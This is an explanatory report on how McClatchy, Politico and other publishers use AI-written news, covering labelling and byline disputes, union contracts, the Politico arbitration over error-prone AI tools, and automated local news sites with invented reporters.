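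On April 9, 2026, the Miami Herald published a story of nearly 1,100 words by Howard Cohen about the supermarket chain Publix, which might retire the scales its customers have used to weigh themselves for decades. Eight days later the Herald ran a "What to Know" version, which condensed the story into bullet points and linked to the original. It was 212 words long, including an AI disclaimer at the bottom.

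Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at the Sacramento Bee and vice chair of its union, told CapRadio (2026) that the tool is supposed to draw only on the articles a journalist gives it. That should make it less likely to invent things than a chatbot answering from its training data. McClatchy made a stronger claim, telling its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026).

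According to the same article, the Bee used the tool in April for a story about sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, who has since resigned from Congress, and one sentence mixed up the experiences of different women who had accused him. The reporters behind the original story had reviewed the new version and missed the error. The Bee later removed the line but published no correction. Greg Farmer, McClatchy's executive vice president of local news, said the journalists had confirmed that the article was factual, and that an editor had thought it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses a statement came from. Even if Farmer is right, the rewriting had made it unclear who said what, a problem a model can cause without inventing anything.

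A summary can also be accurate but of little use. A reporter at the Centre Daily Times in State College, Pennsylvania, wrote that the Pennsylvania Military Museum would stay closed for renovations until the following year. According to What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*, the tool reworked the story into a version for people looking for something to do on Memorial Day weekend, which said that the museum was still closed.

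An older McClatchy tool, which combines summaries of several articles into a list, caused more harm in Boise. In June 2025 one of its lists in the Idaho Statesman said that Clairvoyant Brewing Company was closing. The brewery had announced in January that it would close, but in February it found a way to stay open, and the Statesman had reported both correctly. Mike Edmondson, a co-owner, told The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, that sales had since been down 20% to 50%, depending on the month. The January announcement may explain part of the drop, but people were still calling at least once a week to ask whether the brewery was open. A label that gave the date of each source article would have helped those readers more than one that only mentioned AI.

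### Three newspapers, three labels

The tool's stories carried different labels at different papers. The wording below comes from TheWrap and from Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026).

| Newspaper | Union position, spring 2026 | Label | Whose name readers saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre Daily Times | No union | "Reporting by" the original reporter, "produced with AI assistance" | The reporter's |
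| Miami Herald | Contract gives reporters control over their bylines | "Produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter | The reporter's, as the source |
| Sacramento Bee | Contract lets reporters withhold their bylines | "Edited by" an editor, "produced with AI assistance" | The editor's |

Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, tied the names to the contracts at a staff meeting on March 17. According to people who were there, she said that where reporters had no contract right to remove their bylines, "we're going to use their name". Where they did have that right, McClatchy would still rewrite their work, and an editor could sign the result. The differences among the three papers would be weaker evidence on their own, because the sample is small and the editors might have preferred different wording.

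Reporters at the Bee used this right within weeks of learning about the tool. TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI* reports that Lange heard on March 20 that an editor had asked some of her colleagues to work on the tool's stories. On March 27, 31 of the union's 35 members told management in a letter that they would withhold their bylines from all stories made with the tool. Their contract, ratified in February, allowed this if they gave advance notice. On April 1, the paper's executive editor, Chris Fusco, confirmed that he would not add reporters' names.

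All three papers told readers that AI was involved, so the contracts mainly affected who seemed responsible for the text. "Reporting by" is a truthful credit, but a reader in State College could easily assume that the reporter had also written the new version or at least approved it. The Miami wording makes it clearer that the reporter wrote an earlier version. The Bee's label names an editor who can be asked about the text, unlike the staff-review notes in Cleveland and Baltimore. The Bee also disclosed at the bottom of its stories that it had used a proprietary AI tool.

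Reporters with a contract right to withhold their bylines may still feel pressure to use them. Bryan Clark, an opinion writer and union officer at the Idaho Statesman, told Columbia Journalism Review that his colleagues feared falling behind in page views, which their managers track, if they kept their names off the tool's stories.

### How the disclosures weakened

McClatchy once labelled automated stories prominently. In 2021 it introduced the Miami Herald Bot, which wrote about home sales, and it later built another bot for hurricane updates. The byline named the bot, and a note at the end explained where the data came from. In its public AI guidelines, *To our readers*, McClatchy wrote, "Transparency will always be the rule we live by." It promised similar treatment for any story on which AI had "a substantial impact", with a notice at both the beginning and the end and an explanation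 of how the paper had used the technology.

McClatchy first reduced its disclosure in February 2026 at the Centre Daily Times, one of the papers where it tested the tool. The company replaced the generic AI byline on the paper's AI stories with the names of real reporters, according to The NewsGuild's *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI*. The journalists' union was criticizing the change, but its account is consistent with the labels that other outlets recorded in April.

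At the March 17 meeting, Vetter argued that some of the tool's stories needed no AI label. She said that reporters at the Wichita Eagle and at the News & Observer in Raleigh had chosen to put only their own bylines on drafts they had "substantially" reworked. McClatchy's guidelines instead base the decision on how much the AI contributed, not on how much the reporter changed. If the tool drafts a 400-word explainer and a reporter rewrites half of it, the guidelines require a notice because the AI had a substantial impact, even though Vetter's reasoning would exempt the story because the reporter substantially reworked it.

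Until April 7, every draft of a discover explainer came with an AI disclaimer. The company then changed the tool so that reporters had to add the disclaimer by hand. A reporter on deadline can easily forget to do that, and only the people who made the story would notice that it was missing. The "What to Know" version of the Publix story, published ten days after the change, still had its disclaimer, so the change did not remove the notice from everything the tool wrote.

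McClatchy also took its AI guidelines off the Herald's website that month, leaving an error page. The guidelines were already out of date. In them, McClatchy assured readers worried about hallucinations that "our automated content does not use that type of technology", which was true of the template-based bots but not of stories written by a language model. The Bee's policy still included the same assurance in late April, when CapRadio quoted it. Because McClatchy removed the Herald's page rather than updating it, Herald readers no longer had the written promise to label AI text.

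The April changes are well documented, but McClatchy's reasons for them are unclear, and the company did not answer detailed questions from TheWrap. The outlet interprets the changes as a retreat from public disclosure, which seems likely given what Vetter had said three weeks earlier.

### Why McClatchy wanted reporters' names

Vetter's stated reason was that AI labels gave the software credit for people's work. She told the March meeting that phrases such as "AI summarization" played down the "blood, sweat and tears" that went into the original reporting, which the tool was only reformatting. Her concern is reasonable, since a reader who sees "produced using AI" may suspect that a chatbot supplied facts that a reporter gathered. But the Herald's label already addressed this by crediting the reporter's "original work" separately from the new text.

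Eric Nelson, the vice president of local news, gave a commercial reason at the same meeting. He said McClatchy needed reporters' names to show "authority" to Google, because it was very important to make clear that the stories came from the papers' own reporting. This was his belief, and no test of it has emerged from the meeting. According to Straight Arrow's *Frenemies?*, Google advises publishers to produce original work that people can't find elsewhere, and a shorter version of an article on the same website hardly fits that description.

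Lange told CapRadio that McClatchy wanted to use the reporters' bylines to support a tool they didn't believe in. "They know the public trusts the reporters," she said. Nelson's remark partly supports her, because it shows that the company thought the names had value beyond giving credit, but he was talking about Google's rankings. Lange inferred that McClatchy also meant to make readers trust AI text more, and nobody has reported an executive saying so.

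Management said openly that it wanted more articles. "We need more stories and we need more inventory," Nelson told staff, using the industry's term for pages on which a company can sell advertising. At a town hall meeting that spring, executives said revenue was down $34 million from a year earlier, according to What's New in Publishing, which summarizes reporting by Mark Keierleber of Straight Arrow News. McClatchy's sites were gaining fewer than 4 million new known users a month, down from 15 million the year before. Tony Hunter, the chief executive, told the meeting that traffic at the company's daily papers had dropped 40%. He blamed half of the drop on people using AI answer services instead of Google and, with less certainty, the other half on Google's own AI summaries.

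The tool seemed to be producing some of the traffic McClatchy wanted. It wrote four of the company's top five articles in April. Those hits are weak evidence of how well the typical version did, since a tool that produces so many stories has many chances at a hit. Peter Talbot, a criminal justice reporter at the News Tribune in Tacoma, said in NWPB's *McClatchy is using AI generated content on Northwest news sites* (2026) that McClatchy's older AI roundups tended to get fewer page views than his original stories and almost no comments.

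Keierleber suggested that the AI stories bring easy clicks but not the loyalty that makes people subscribe. The subscriber losses fit this explanation but don't prove it, because McClatchy was losing search traffic at the same time. The company could test it by comparing subscriptions at papers that use the tool heavily with those at papers that rarely use it.

### Grievances over notice to staff

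Unions at the Miami Herald, the Bee and the Kansas City Star filed grievances, which are formal complaints that an employer has broken a union contract, in April. By the end of the month, the unions at the Idaho Statesman and at McClatchy's papers in Washington State had done the same. All the grievances concerned clauses that require advance notice, normally 30 days, of major technological changes (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*).

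The unions were therefore asking whether McClatchy had told its employees about the tool in time, not whether it had told readers. A company could give 30 days' notice and then publish every AI story without a label. The dispute still brought the tool to public attention, because reporters were the first people outside management who could recognize its output. When the tool rewrites a story, the original reporter has a good chance of noticing.

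Kristine Sherred, a union leader and the food reporter at Tacoma's News Tribune, told Columbia Journalism Review (*The Fight over AI at McClatchy*, 2026) about a story on Buddy, a golden retriever who rode in a motorcycle sidecar. Her colleagues found a second version on the paper's website, with whole paragraphs subtly rewritten to suit readers elsewhere. The original had made clear that Buddy lived in nearby Gig Harbor. Nobody had told the staff about the experiment, and readers who saw only the new version would have had little reason to suspect one.

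The tool led journalists at the Centre Daily Times to unionize. In late April a handful of them began talking about organizing after hearing that reporters at other McClatchy papers were refusing to put their bylines on AI stories. Within two weeks all seven had signed union cards. McClatchy recognized the union voluntarily, as it had at five other newsrooms in recent years, and the two sides agreed on a contract by August. The contract lets journalists withhold their bylines from AI-assisted stories "without penalty", according to The NewsGuild's *Centre Daily Times journalists of Central Pennsylvania win first contract*, and requires 30 days' notice of major new technology.

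The byline rights in State College, Sacramento and Miami let reporters withhold their names. If every reporter at a paper did so, the company could comply by printing no byline and no AI notice. To guarantee readers a label, a union needs a contract clause requiring one.

### The contract that required disclosure

Journalists at five papers in Washington and Idaho won such a clause in summer 2026, a year after they started bargaining. Much of the early argument was over a sentence in which McClatchy would promise that people would direct and review any content "created by Generative AI" before publication. In January 2026 the company struck out the unions' sentence and suggested limiting the promise to content "substantially created" that way.

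NWPB described the company's condition differently, saying the requirement would apply only if the content "substantially relies" on people's work. Clark later described a tentative agreement in similar terms. Under NWPB's wording, a model could turn a police press release into a news story without review, because the story would not rely on a reporter's work, while under the other wording an article that a model half wrote might escape review. Sherred said it was unclear what the company's phrase meant.

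The unions had reason to want the promise in a contract. McClatchy already had AI guidelines, and Clark did not think they were terrible, "but they can change it anytime they like," he told Columbia Journalism Review in January. Three months later the guidelines disappeared from the Herald's website. McClatchy can't withdraw a contract that way. If it breaks one, the union can file a grievance and, if that fails, have an outside arbitrator decide the dispute.

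On May 26, journalists at the five papers went on strike for a day. Their unions represented 52 people, 31 of them in Washington, according to KNKX's *Pacific Northwest newspapers secure contract with McClatchy* (2026). Strikers at the Idaho Statesman objected to AI versions that carried reporters' names. Noah Daly, who covers Boise's suburbs, said in East Idaho News' *Idaho Statesman journalists walk off the job over wages, AI concerns* that when the tool made a mistake, people would attribute it to the reporter, "and then we lose credibility". The unions also complained about low pay and accused McClatchy of bargaining in bad faith.

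A new offer followed immediately, and members had ratified a three-year contract by early July. McClatchy must now tell readers when it uses AI-generated content. A person must also review anything AI generates before publication, according to Salish Current's *Bellingham Herald union members ratify new contract after strike* (2026), so the "substantially" condition seems to have been dropped. The same article reports that the company can't use AI to impersonate journalists, replace staff or cut their hours, and can't discipline members for a chatbot's mistakes.

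The strike probably contributed less to the disclosure rule than to the raises. Months earlier, Clark had told The Stranger that McClatchy had tentatively agreed to label AI-generated content clearly. During the strike, Sherred said in *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations* (West, 2026) that the talks had made progress on AI and were stuck on wages. The company seems to have been more willing to concede a label than a higher salary floor, which stayed at the $52,000 it had already offered.

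### The September layoffs

On September 10, McClatchy laid off journalists across the country. Some papers lost as much as 30% of their staff, according to *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* (Patton, 2026). The NewsGuild counted more than 90 unionized employees laid off at 17 publications. Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future* reports that the Miami Herald lost 20 union members and five managers, about a quarter of its newsroom. That spring, the company had defended its AI plans by saying it had 35 more reporting positions than a year earlier.

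The Idaho Statesman lost ten reporters and three of its four editors in layoffs, which left nine people. Its contract still required a person to review every AI story and the company to disclose AI use, but breaches became harder to catch. One editor now had to do much of the work that four had shared, and fewer reporters were left to notice a rewritten article with no label.

Many employees suspected that AI was behind the cuts. Lange said AI was "clearly part of the plan moving forward" because McClatchy had invested so much in it. The evidence on the company's motive is mixed. An anonymous person close to the decision told the New York Times that the layoffs were about business performance in some areas, not AI. When the Idaho union formally requested information, the company replied that the layoffs were not due to an inability to pay wages.

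The contracts offer some protection against AI-related layoffs, though it is imperfect. Under the Bee's contract, introducing AI can't "directly" lead to layoffs, but Lange thinks the word "directly" gives the company a lot of room. McClatchy could cut a job in September for financial reasons and use the tool to produce more stories in October, and a union would struggle to prove a direct link. Clark, who lost his own job at the Statesman, said the Idaho contract was more explicit. He said the union would go to arbitration if McClatchy tried to replace the laid-off journalists' work with AI.

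### Project Catalyst and Trend Hunter

Executives were much clearer about AI's role at a virtual staff meeting on November 6. Nieman Lab, a site that covers the news business, obtained a recording of the meeting. Executives said that paid digital subscribers had fallen 17% in a year and unique visitors (different people using the websites) had fallen 39%, according to Keierleber (2026), in *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*. They told employees that the local journalism McClatchy had relied on was no longer a viable business.

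McClatchy's answer was Project Catalyst, a restructuring of the whole company around AI. Jeff Dorsey, the chief operating officer, said it would put AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, "directly into the daily workflow". The project was also meant to raise cash "to keep the business afloat". These statements confirm that McClatchy intends to automate much of its work. They don't show that the plan caused the layoffs, which came two months earlier.

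McClatchy also presented four new websites, on crime, the coastal South, the outdoors and college sports, which feature AI-generated articles and sponsored content. The sites depend on Trend Hunter, a company McClatchy bought in 2024. Trend Hunter uses AI to spot consumer trends and runs an online store selling products such as rosemary oil and "magic" mushroom coffee. Articles credited to Trend Hunter's staff about dubious health trends had already appeared on McClatchy newspapers' websites, and some of the papers had promoted its products on social media.

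The newspaper contracts may do little for readers of these sites. A reporter in Tacoma can object if the tool rewrites her story without a label, but an article that starts with a consumer trend has no original reporter who could do so. Unless the new sites have unionized staff with similar terms, nobody there will have a contractual right to insist on disclosure.

Trend Hunter's articles also make it harder to say how much of a McClatchy newspaper is AI text. Mills Rodrigo cites a technical analysis by Straight Arrow News that found AI-generated content in up to 20% of the articles on the websites of the Miami Herald and the Kansas City Star. Mills Rodrigo does not explain how the analysis identified AI text, and the result could depend heavily on the method. A count of labelled stories would miss the unlabelled explainers, while a detector would catch many of those but might also flag human-written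 articles polished with AI. The result also depends on whether the sample included Trend Hunter's articles. The 20% figure is about twice the 9.1% in the national audit, but it is a maximum, and the two numbers may not measure the same thing.

### Compulsory use in December

In April, managers and union members at the Charlotte Observer agreed that reporters could choose whether to use the tool. By December, McClatchy had made it compulsory at the five Washington and Idaho papers. According to a Poynter report relayed in *McClatchy forcing reporters to use AI at Wash., Idaho newspapers* (Buchanan, 2026), reporters must use the tool at least once a week to create stories that summarize their own earlier work, and those who don't will get verbal warnings. The unions say that the tool has made errors and that the order breaks their contracts.

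The July contract bans mandatory production quotas in performance reviews, and an order to produce one AI story a week looks much like a quota. McClatchy could argue that a verbal warning is not a performance review. Another term prevents AI from doing union members' work without their direct control, but the order might satisfy it because the reporters would operate the tool themselves. An arbitrator may have to decide whether the order violates either term.

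The order could also lead McClatchy and the union to disagree about whether a heavily rewritten draft counts as AI-generated content, which the contract requires the company to disclose. A reporter who has to run her own story through the tool will probably correct the result, and may rewrite much of it to protect her reputation. By the reasoning Vetter gave in March, a draft rewritten that heavily needs no AI label.

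## Politico and other union contracts that govern AI use

In November 2025, an arbitrator found that Politico, a political news company based outside Washington, had broken its union contract by launching two AI products without telling the union or having people check the output. The McClatchy unions can cite this ruling if they take their complaints to an arbitrator. Politico isn't a local newspaper, but the dispute shows in detail how a union can enforce a rule about AI.

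### How a contract differs from a policy

Politico's contract with the Washington-Baltimore News Guild (2024) lets management adopt or drop workplace policies without the union's consent, as long as it gives the union 20 business days' notice. Changing the contract itself requires a written agreement signed by both sides.

A newspaper's public AI policy is as easy to change as those workplace policies, and readers usually can't make the paper follow it. But a union can file a grievance when a company breaks their contract. If meetings with management don't settle it, the union can take it to arbitration, where an outsider acceptable to both sides hears the evidence and issues a binding decision.

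Politico's contract does not let the arbitrator add terms to it, so the union can't use arbitration to get a label telling readers about AI use that it failed to win in bargaining.

### What Politico promised

The union got its first contract after 20 months of negotiations, according to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO and E&E News staffers ink first contract*. Its AI article allows Politico to adopt new AI technology, but if the technology will "materially and substantively impact" union members' duties, the company must give 60 days' notice and, if asked, bargain over the effects. If the two sides can't agree, Politico can go ahead with its final proposal, so this clause can only delay a tool.

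Another sentence in the article has no time limit. It requires Politico and its employees to follow the company's standards of journalistic ethics and involve "human oversight" when they use AI to assist with newsgathering. The union can therefore ask an arbitrator to enforce ethics standards that would otherwise be only a policy. But the contract leaves Politico free to change its editorial guidelines, so the company could weaken the standards without changing the clause.

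Most of the remaining AI terms protect jobs. For example, a journalist who loses her job because of AI gets ten extra weeks of severance pay. A separate article of the contract forbids Politico to use a journalist's byline if she objects. The article on AI does not require a label for readers.

### The two products

Politico used the first product, Live Summaries, to cover the Democratic National Convention and the vice presidential debate in 2024. Its text went onto the homepage without human editing. The NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations* (2025) alleges that one summary contained "criminal migrants", a phrase barred by Politico's stylebook, and attributed political actions to the wrong people. It also alleges that Politico quietly removed the errors instead of following its normal correction procedure. If so, people who had already read the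 summary got no notice that it was wrong.

The other product, Report Builder, launched in March 2025 for subscribers to Politico Pro, an expensive service for people who work on policy. It used Politico's archive to write reports on almost any policy topic a subscriber asked for. Politico developed the tool with the company Capitol AI.

Staff members tested Report Builder by asking what two nonexistent groups, the "Basket Weavers Guild" and the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers," were lobbying Congress about. Tani (2025), in *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*, reports that the tool described the basket weavers as concerned about a data privacy proposal and the plumbers as supporting a bill on taxing tips. The bill was real, which made the answer more convincing.

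These examples show that the tool could invent a position for a group it had no information about. A subscriber is unlikely to ask about left-handed plumbers, so we can't tell from them how often the tool failed in normal use, but a lobbyist might well ask about a small trade association that Politico had never covered. In response to an ordinary query, the tool also produced a report on Indiana that referred to the "potential overturning" of Roe v. Wade, nearly three years after the Supreme Court overturned it. Politico's product team fixed that error.

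### Whether newsroom standards applied

At the July 2025 hearing, Politico's main defense was that Report Builder was "outside the newsroom". Joe Schatz, the deputy editor in chief, had served on the company's bargaining committee for the contract. He argued that newsroom standards did not apply to the tool's reports because the product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff did not review the reports. Asked whether he would publish some of the faulty reports as articles, he replied that the text "does not reflect reality, so in that sense, no" (Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*, relaying a Nieman Lab report on the transcript). MediaPost also quoted his testimony that a report was "not an article".

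This argument has some merit. Politico had compared the tool to a search engine for its own reporting, and nobody expects an editor to approve search results. The company also prominently warned users that the tool was still being tested. Politico said subscribers had requested customizable summaries of its content more than any other feature and were "thrilled" with the early results.

But Report Builder wrote new sentences, put a headline on them and cited journalists' bylined work, whereas a search engine sends people to articles that somebody edited. If Politico's argument had succeeded, any publisher could have avoided a human oversight clause by giving the job to its engineers, because the lack of editorial review would have become a reason for not requiring it.

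### The ruling and the remedy

The arbitrator ruled for the union on November 26, 2025. According to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that Politico had launched both products without the required notice, bargaining or human oversight. He also found that Live Summaries contained factual errors that Politico had not corrected, and that Report Builder's reports contained "glaring errors". Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* quotes him calling some of the tool's material "erroneous and even absurd".

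This description of the decision comes mostly from the winning side, but Politico's leaders didn't dispute it. In a statement to staff, they said they respected the decision and would honor the contract. They also said the company did "not plan on being left behind". *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) reproduces the statement in full.

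The arbitrator wrote that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match human accuracy and reliability. Language models have improved a good deal since 2024, and a newer tool might make far fewer mistakes. Politico would still break the contract if it launched such a tool in the same way, because the contract requires notice and human involvement regardless of how accurate the software is.

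The two sides then negotiated for about six months over what Politico should do. In May 2026 the company agreed to shut down Report Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, according to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. This went further than the notice clause required, since Politico could have launched a tool after 60 days of bargaining if the tool met the oversight requirement. The announcement does not mention corrections for subscribers who received faulty reports.

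The NewsGuild calls the ruling an important precedent for the whole American news industry. Other unions can cite it, but an arbitrator decides only what one contract means. The ruling would not bind a newspaper whose contract has no human oversight clause.

### Who gets a label

Some unions have won contract terms that require publishers to tell readers when they use AI. In July 2024, *Mashable, PC Mag, and Lifehacker win unprecedented AI protections* (Deck, 2024) reported on a new contract at three websites owned by Ziff Davis. If the company uses AI to "create, curate, or modify" any content, even in part, it must label the result "AI-Generated Content". The rule applies in any publication that carries the bylines of current or former union members, according to The NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*.

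This clause gives an editor much less discretion than a policy that covers only "significant" use. The school board story that a model drafted from a reporter's notes would need a label, however long she spent rewriting it. An article she wrote herself would also need one if the company used AI to trim it, and the label "AI-Generated Content" would then be misleading. The clause also leaves unclear whether "the company" uses AI when a reporter uses a chatbot on her own initiative.

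The Philadelphia Inquirer's contract puts more emphasis on human involvement. Employees approved the three-year agreement by 156 votes to 4, according to Editor and Publisher's *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails*, published in October 2026. Union members must take part in creating or verifying AI-generated content, and in developing the AI tools. The paper can't publish realistic AI images or videos for editorial purposes, and it can't use AI to imitate employees without their consent. Employees can also take their names off AI-generated content.

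None of those terms requires a label. The Inquirer's promise to disclose significant AI use is in its public policy, which management can change. If management dropped that promise, a union member would still have to help create or verify an AI-generated article, but readers might not know that software had written it.

The table compares these terms with others that unions have won or demanded.

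| Newsroom | Status | Terms that affect what readers get | Terms that protect jobs or names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | Won in 2024 | Human oversight of AI in newsgathering | Notice, extra severance, control of bylines |
| Ziff Davis websites | Won in 2024 | Label on AI content | Label separates AI content from members' work |
| The New Republic | Won | AI can't be the primary tool for creating editorial work | No layoffs or pay cuts because of AI |
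| Philadelphia Inquirer | Won in 2026 | Human role in AI content, no realistic AI images | Byline removal, no imitation without consent |
| New York Times | Sought, April 2026 | Disclosure and human oversight | Byline removal, share of AI licensing revenue |
| ProPublica | Sought, April 2026 | None reported | No layoffs because of AI |
| EdSource | Sought, April 2026 | None reported | Byline removal, union approval of AI tools |

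The contract covering the five McClatchy papers in Washington and Idaho requires disclosure to readers, as Ziff Davis's does. The byline rights in the table, like those at the Sacramento Bee, don't guarantee readers a label.

### Why employers resist

New York Times management has a written rule against using generative AI in the newsroom without human guidance and review. The union asked for its contract to require human oversight, but at a bargaining session on April 27, 2026, management struck out or altered that proposal and most of the union's others. Columbia Journalism Review reports that managers want flexibility because the technology is changing. They did offer not to create digital replicas of reporters without consent.

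Journalists at ProPublica, an investigative reporting nonprofit, went on strike for a day that month after more than two years of negotiations. Tyson Evans, ProPublica's chief product and brand officer, gave a similar reason, saying he was wary of commitments in a multiyear contract because it was "just too soon to know exactly where these tools will end up."

Some union leaders share part of that concern. In the Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*, Tony Winton, of the union that represents Associated Press journalists, compared bargaining over AI to "nailing Jell-O to the wall" because the technology changes as soon as the two sides settle something. A list of approved programs could well be out of date within a year. A requirement to label AI text or have a person check it should last much longer because it applies whichever program wrote the text. Politico signed its AI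 clause before launching either product, and the clause covered both.

The Times could also agree to human oversight for three years and renegotiate if the rule became impractical. Keeping oversight as a policy lets management avoid arbitration and change the rule without asking anyone.

### A protest over a chatbot in Akron

Journalists at two Ohio papers, the Akron Beacon Journal and the Record-Courier, used their byline rights to protest a chatbot. USA Today Co., which owns both papers, had added the chatbot, DeeperDive, to their websites to summarize their coverage. For 14 days beginning October 28, 2026, a period that included the November election, union members withheld their bylines from stories that featured the chatbot.

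According to The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026), USA Today Co.'s chatbot DeeperDive invented facts, and once, in October, it replaced a murder suspect's name with the name of the reporter covering the case. The union argued that the chatbot broke the company's own rule requiring a "human in the loop" before publication. If a chatbot writes its answer while the reader waits, no editor can read it first, so the company would have to change either the product or the rule.

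The journalists had no obvious way to enforce their demand that the company follow its policy, but they could withhold their bylines, which their union describes as a right. For two weeks around an election, readers could not see who had written the human reporters' stories, and the protest by itself did nothing to remove the chatbot's summaries.

### What contracts can't cover

The NewsGuild counts more than two dozen union contracts with language on AI. The count is undated but seems to come from 2025, and unions have won more clauses since. It includes magazines and websites as well as newspapers. Even if there were now 50 such contracts covering five newspapers each, both generous guesses, they would reach 250 of the country's roughly 5,400 papers, or less than 5%.

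Many journalists have no union to bargain for them. CJR cites a 2022 Pew Research Center survey in which about one in six journalists at American news outlets belonged to a union, and another 41% said they would join one if they could. The seven journalists in State College showed that a small staff can organize quickly, but a paper's only reporter may have nobody to organize with.

A contract may also fail to cover text from outside the newsroom. Politico's contract lets the company buy content from freelancers and other suppliers, and its AI clause covers technology used by "POLITICO or its employees". If a paper with the same clause bought a supplement like the one in the Chicago Sun-Times, its union might struggle to show that the paper itself had used AI.

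Enforcement is also slow. Under Politico's contract, a complaint on behalf of the whole union can take up to 85 business days, about four months, before the two sides have chosen an arbitrator. The contract sets no deadline for the hearing or the decision. The union dates its first grievances to August 2024, so the ruling took about 15 months and the agreement to shut down the tools took another six. Both came long after the presidential election, too late for voters who had seen a false summary on the night of the vice presidential debate.

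The Politico union's right to take grievances to arbitration also expires with its contract on January 31, 2027. American employers must usually keep most other terms in place while they negotiate a new contract, but a union without arbitration would have to complain to the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency that CJR describes as underfunded and understaffed.

Even a strong union represents journalists, whose interests only partly match those of readers. Both want accurate stories, and a reporter whose name is on an article has a personal reason to object when software gets it wrong. But the NewsGuild campaigns for AI to be limited to "assistance, not for original work creation", and people in a town with no reporter might prefer a labelled AI summary of the council minutes to no story. Politico's subscribers had asked for something like Report Builder but had no vote on whether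 to repair it or shut it down.

Readers can't file a grievance under Politico's contract, because a grievance is a dispute between the company and the union. A subscriber who received a false report would have to persuade the union to act. Readers would also have no say if the union traded a labelling clause for a raise in the next contract.

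## Prism News and other automated local news sites

Union contracts can't protect readers of a news site that has no journalists. Automated local news sites present themselves as local news, but software produces most of their articles and they employ few or no reporters. Maggie Scales counted four AI networks publishing information about Lexington, a Boston suburb, for the Lexington Observer, which employs human reporters. Only one of the four claims to be a news outlet. Kennedy (2026) describes her findings in *How to fight back against AI-generated local news and pink slime* and says AI outlets around Boston have gone from a few to a "plethora" within a month or two.

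### How a site earns money without reporters

Automated local news sites use software to collect other outlets' articles, press releases, Facebook posts or transcripts of council meetings. A language model rewrites this material as a news story, and another program can add a headline, a picture and an author's name before publishing it. Covering one more town costs almost nothing, so each site can keep running on very little income.

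In spring 2025 Patch, a network of local news sites, announced PatchAM, a set of newsletters that software assembles from other outlets' articles, event calendars and posts on Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods. By March 2026 PatchAM had nearly a million subscribers in 14,000 communities, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Hyperlocal AI with a Million Subscribers* (2026). That is an average of about 70 per community, far too few to pay for an editor, but Patch can sell the whole audience to a national advertiser such as T-Mobile. People chose the items for an earlier version, which covered far fewer places. Patch ended it in 2023 because it wasn't viable.

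Some sites sell subscriptions, such as South Shore News, which uses AI to cover government meetings in 19 Massachusetts communities. Others get political funding. Kennedy cites a Columbia Journalism Review investigation that found partisan networks on both sides running more than 60 sites that posed as Ohio local news outlets during the 2026 campaign for governor. Critics call such sites "pink slime", whether or not AI writes the articles, and some now use the term for any low-quality automated news.

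Owners can also make money from a site's search ranking by selling the site, or by selling links on it to businesses that want to rank higher. Search engines rank a website higher if it has published steadily and other sites link to it. The people behind the South Florida Standard, which published three stories a day in early 2026, said they had planned to raise its search ranking and then sell it, according to Mediaite's *Florida News Site Shuts Down After Getting Busted for Fake AI Reporters*.

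The site's editor in chief, Sofia Delgado, was supposedly a bilingual mother of two from the city of Hialeah. Payne (2026), in *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’*, revealed that AI had created Delgado, her staff and their photos, and had rewritten their articles from real news outlets. Like the Argonaut in the national audit, the site had invented reporters, but this time investigators could trace the operator. According to PetaPixel's *These Reporters Working at Local Florida News Website Were Actually AI-Generated* (2026), the operator's network has 17 sites.

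The investigators found shared source code on three supposedly local outlets, and an analyst told WLRN (2026), a Miami public radio station, that he was "99% confident" one operator managed them. At least nine of the sites' "reporters" had the same names as people accused or convicted of fraud or conspiracy. The code also contained links to a firm that manages clients' reputations online. The sites may have been meant to make a search for such a name bring up a harmless local journalist alongside the court case. If so, they had little need for regular readers, because the articles mainly had to appear in search results.

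### Prism News in northern Michigan

Prism News told the public that AI ran its whole operation. The company had four employees in Tel Aviv, none of whom seems to have worked in media before. In its launch press release in May 2026, Prism said that about one in five Americans had little or no local news coverage and that it had built its platform "to fix that". It offered more than 200 publications for audiences including county residents, sourdough bakers, drone racers and employees of the accounting firm KPMG.

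Prism Grand Traverse County, one of these sites, covered northwest Michigan, which already had working newsrooms, including Interlochen Public Radio (IPR). In *Michigan’s newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others’ reporting*, IPR reporter Maxwell Howard (2026) found that the new site rewrote local journalists' stories under invented bylines. One AI-generated article was about the farm of Jonah Ezell, a chicken farmer.

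Daniel Koren, Prism's head of growth partnerships, denied that the company copied articles. He told Emily Horne's newsletter *Spin Class* that the system used licensed AI search tools to gather facts from several independent sources, then wrote "a completely new article", often with a different structure and angle (*The Tiny Israeli Start-Up Behind Hundreds of AI Pink Slime News Sites*, 2026). In his explanation, he did not mention asking the original publishers for permission or paying them.

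A local story may not have several independent sources. Allan Leibowitz, an Australian journalist who runs digitalDrummer, a site about electronic drums, discovered Prism when Koren emailed him a Prism article and suggested that he share it. The article reworked one of Leibowitz's own. He then checked ten stories he had published between June 10 and July 15, 2026, and found corresponding Prism articles for eight. Some of his stories drew on his own interviews and on tests of drum modules' response times, which manufacturers generally don't publish. The article Koren sent him used an outdated version of his results to name the fastest and slowest modules.

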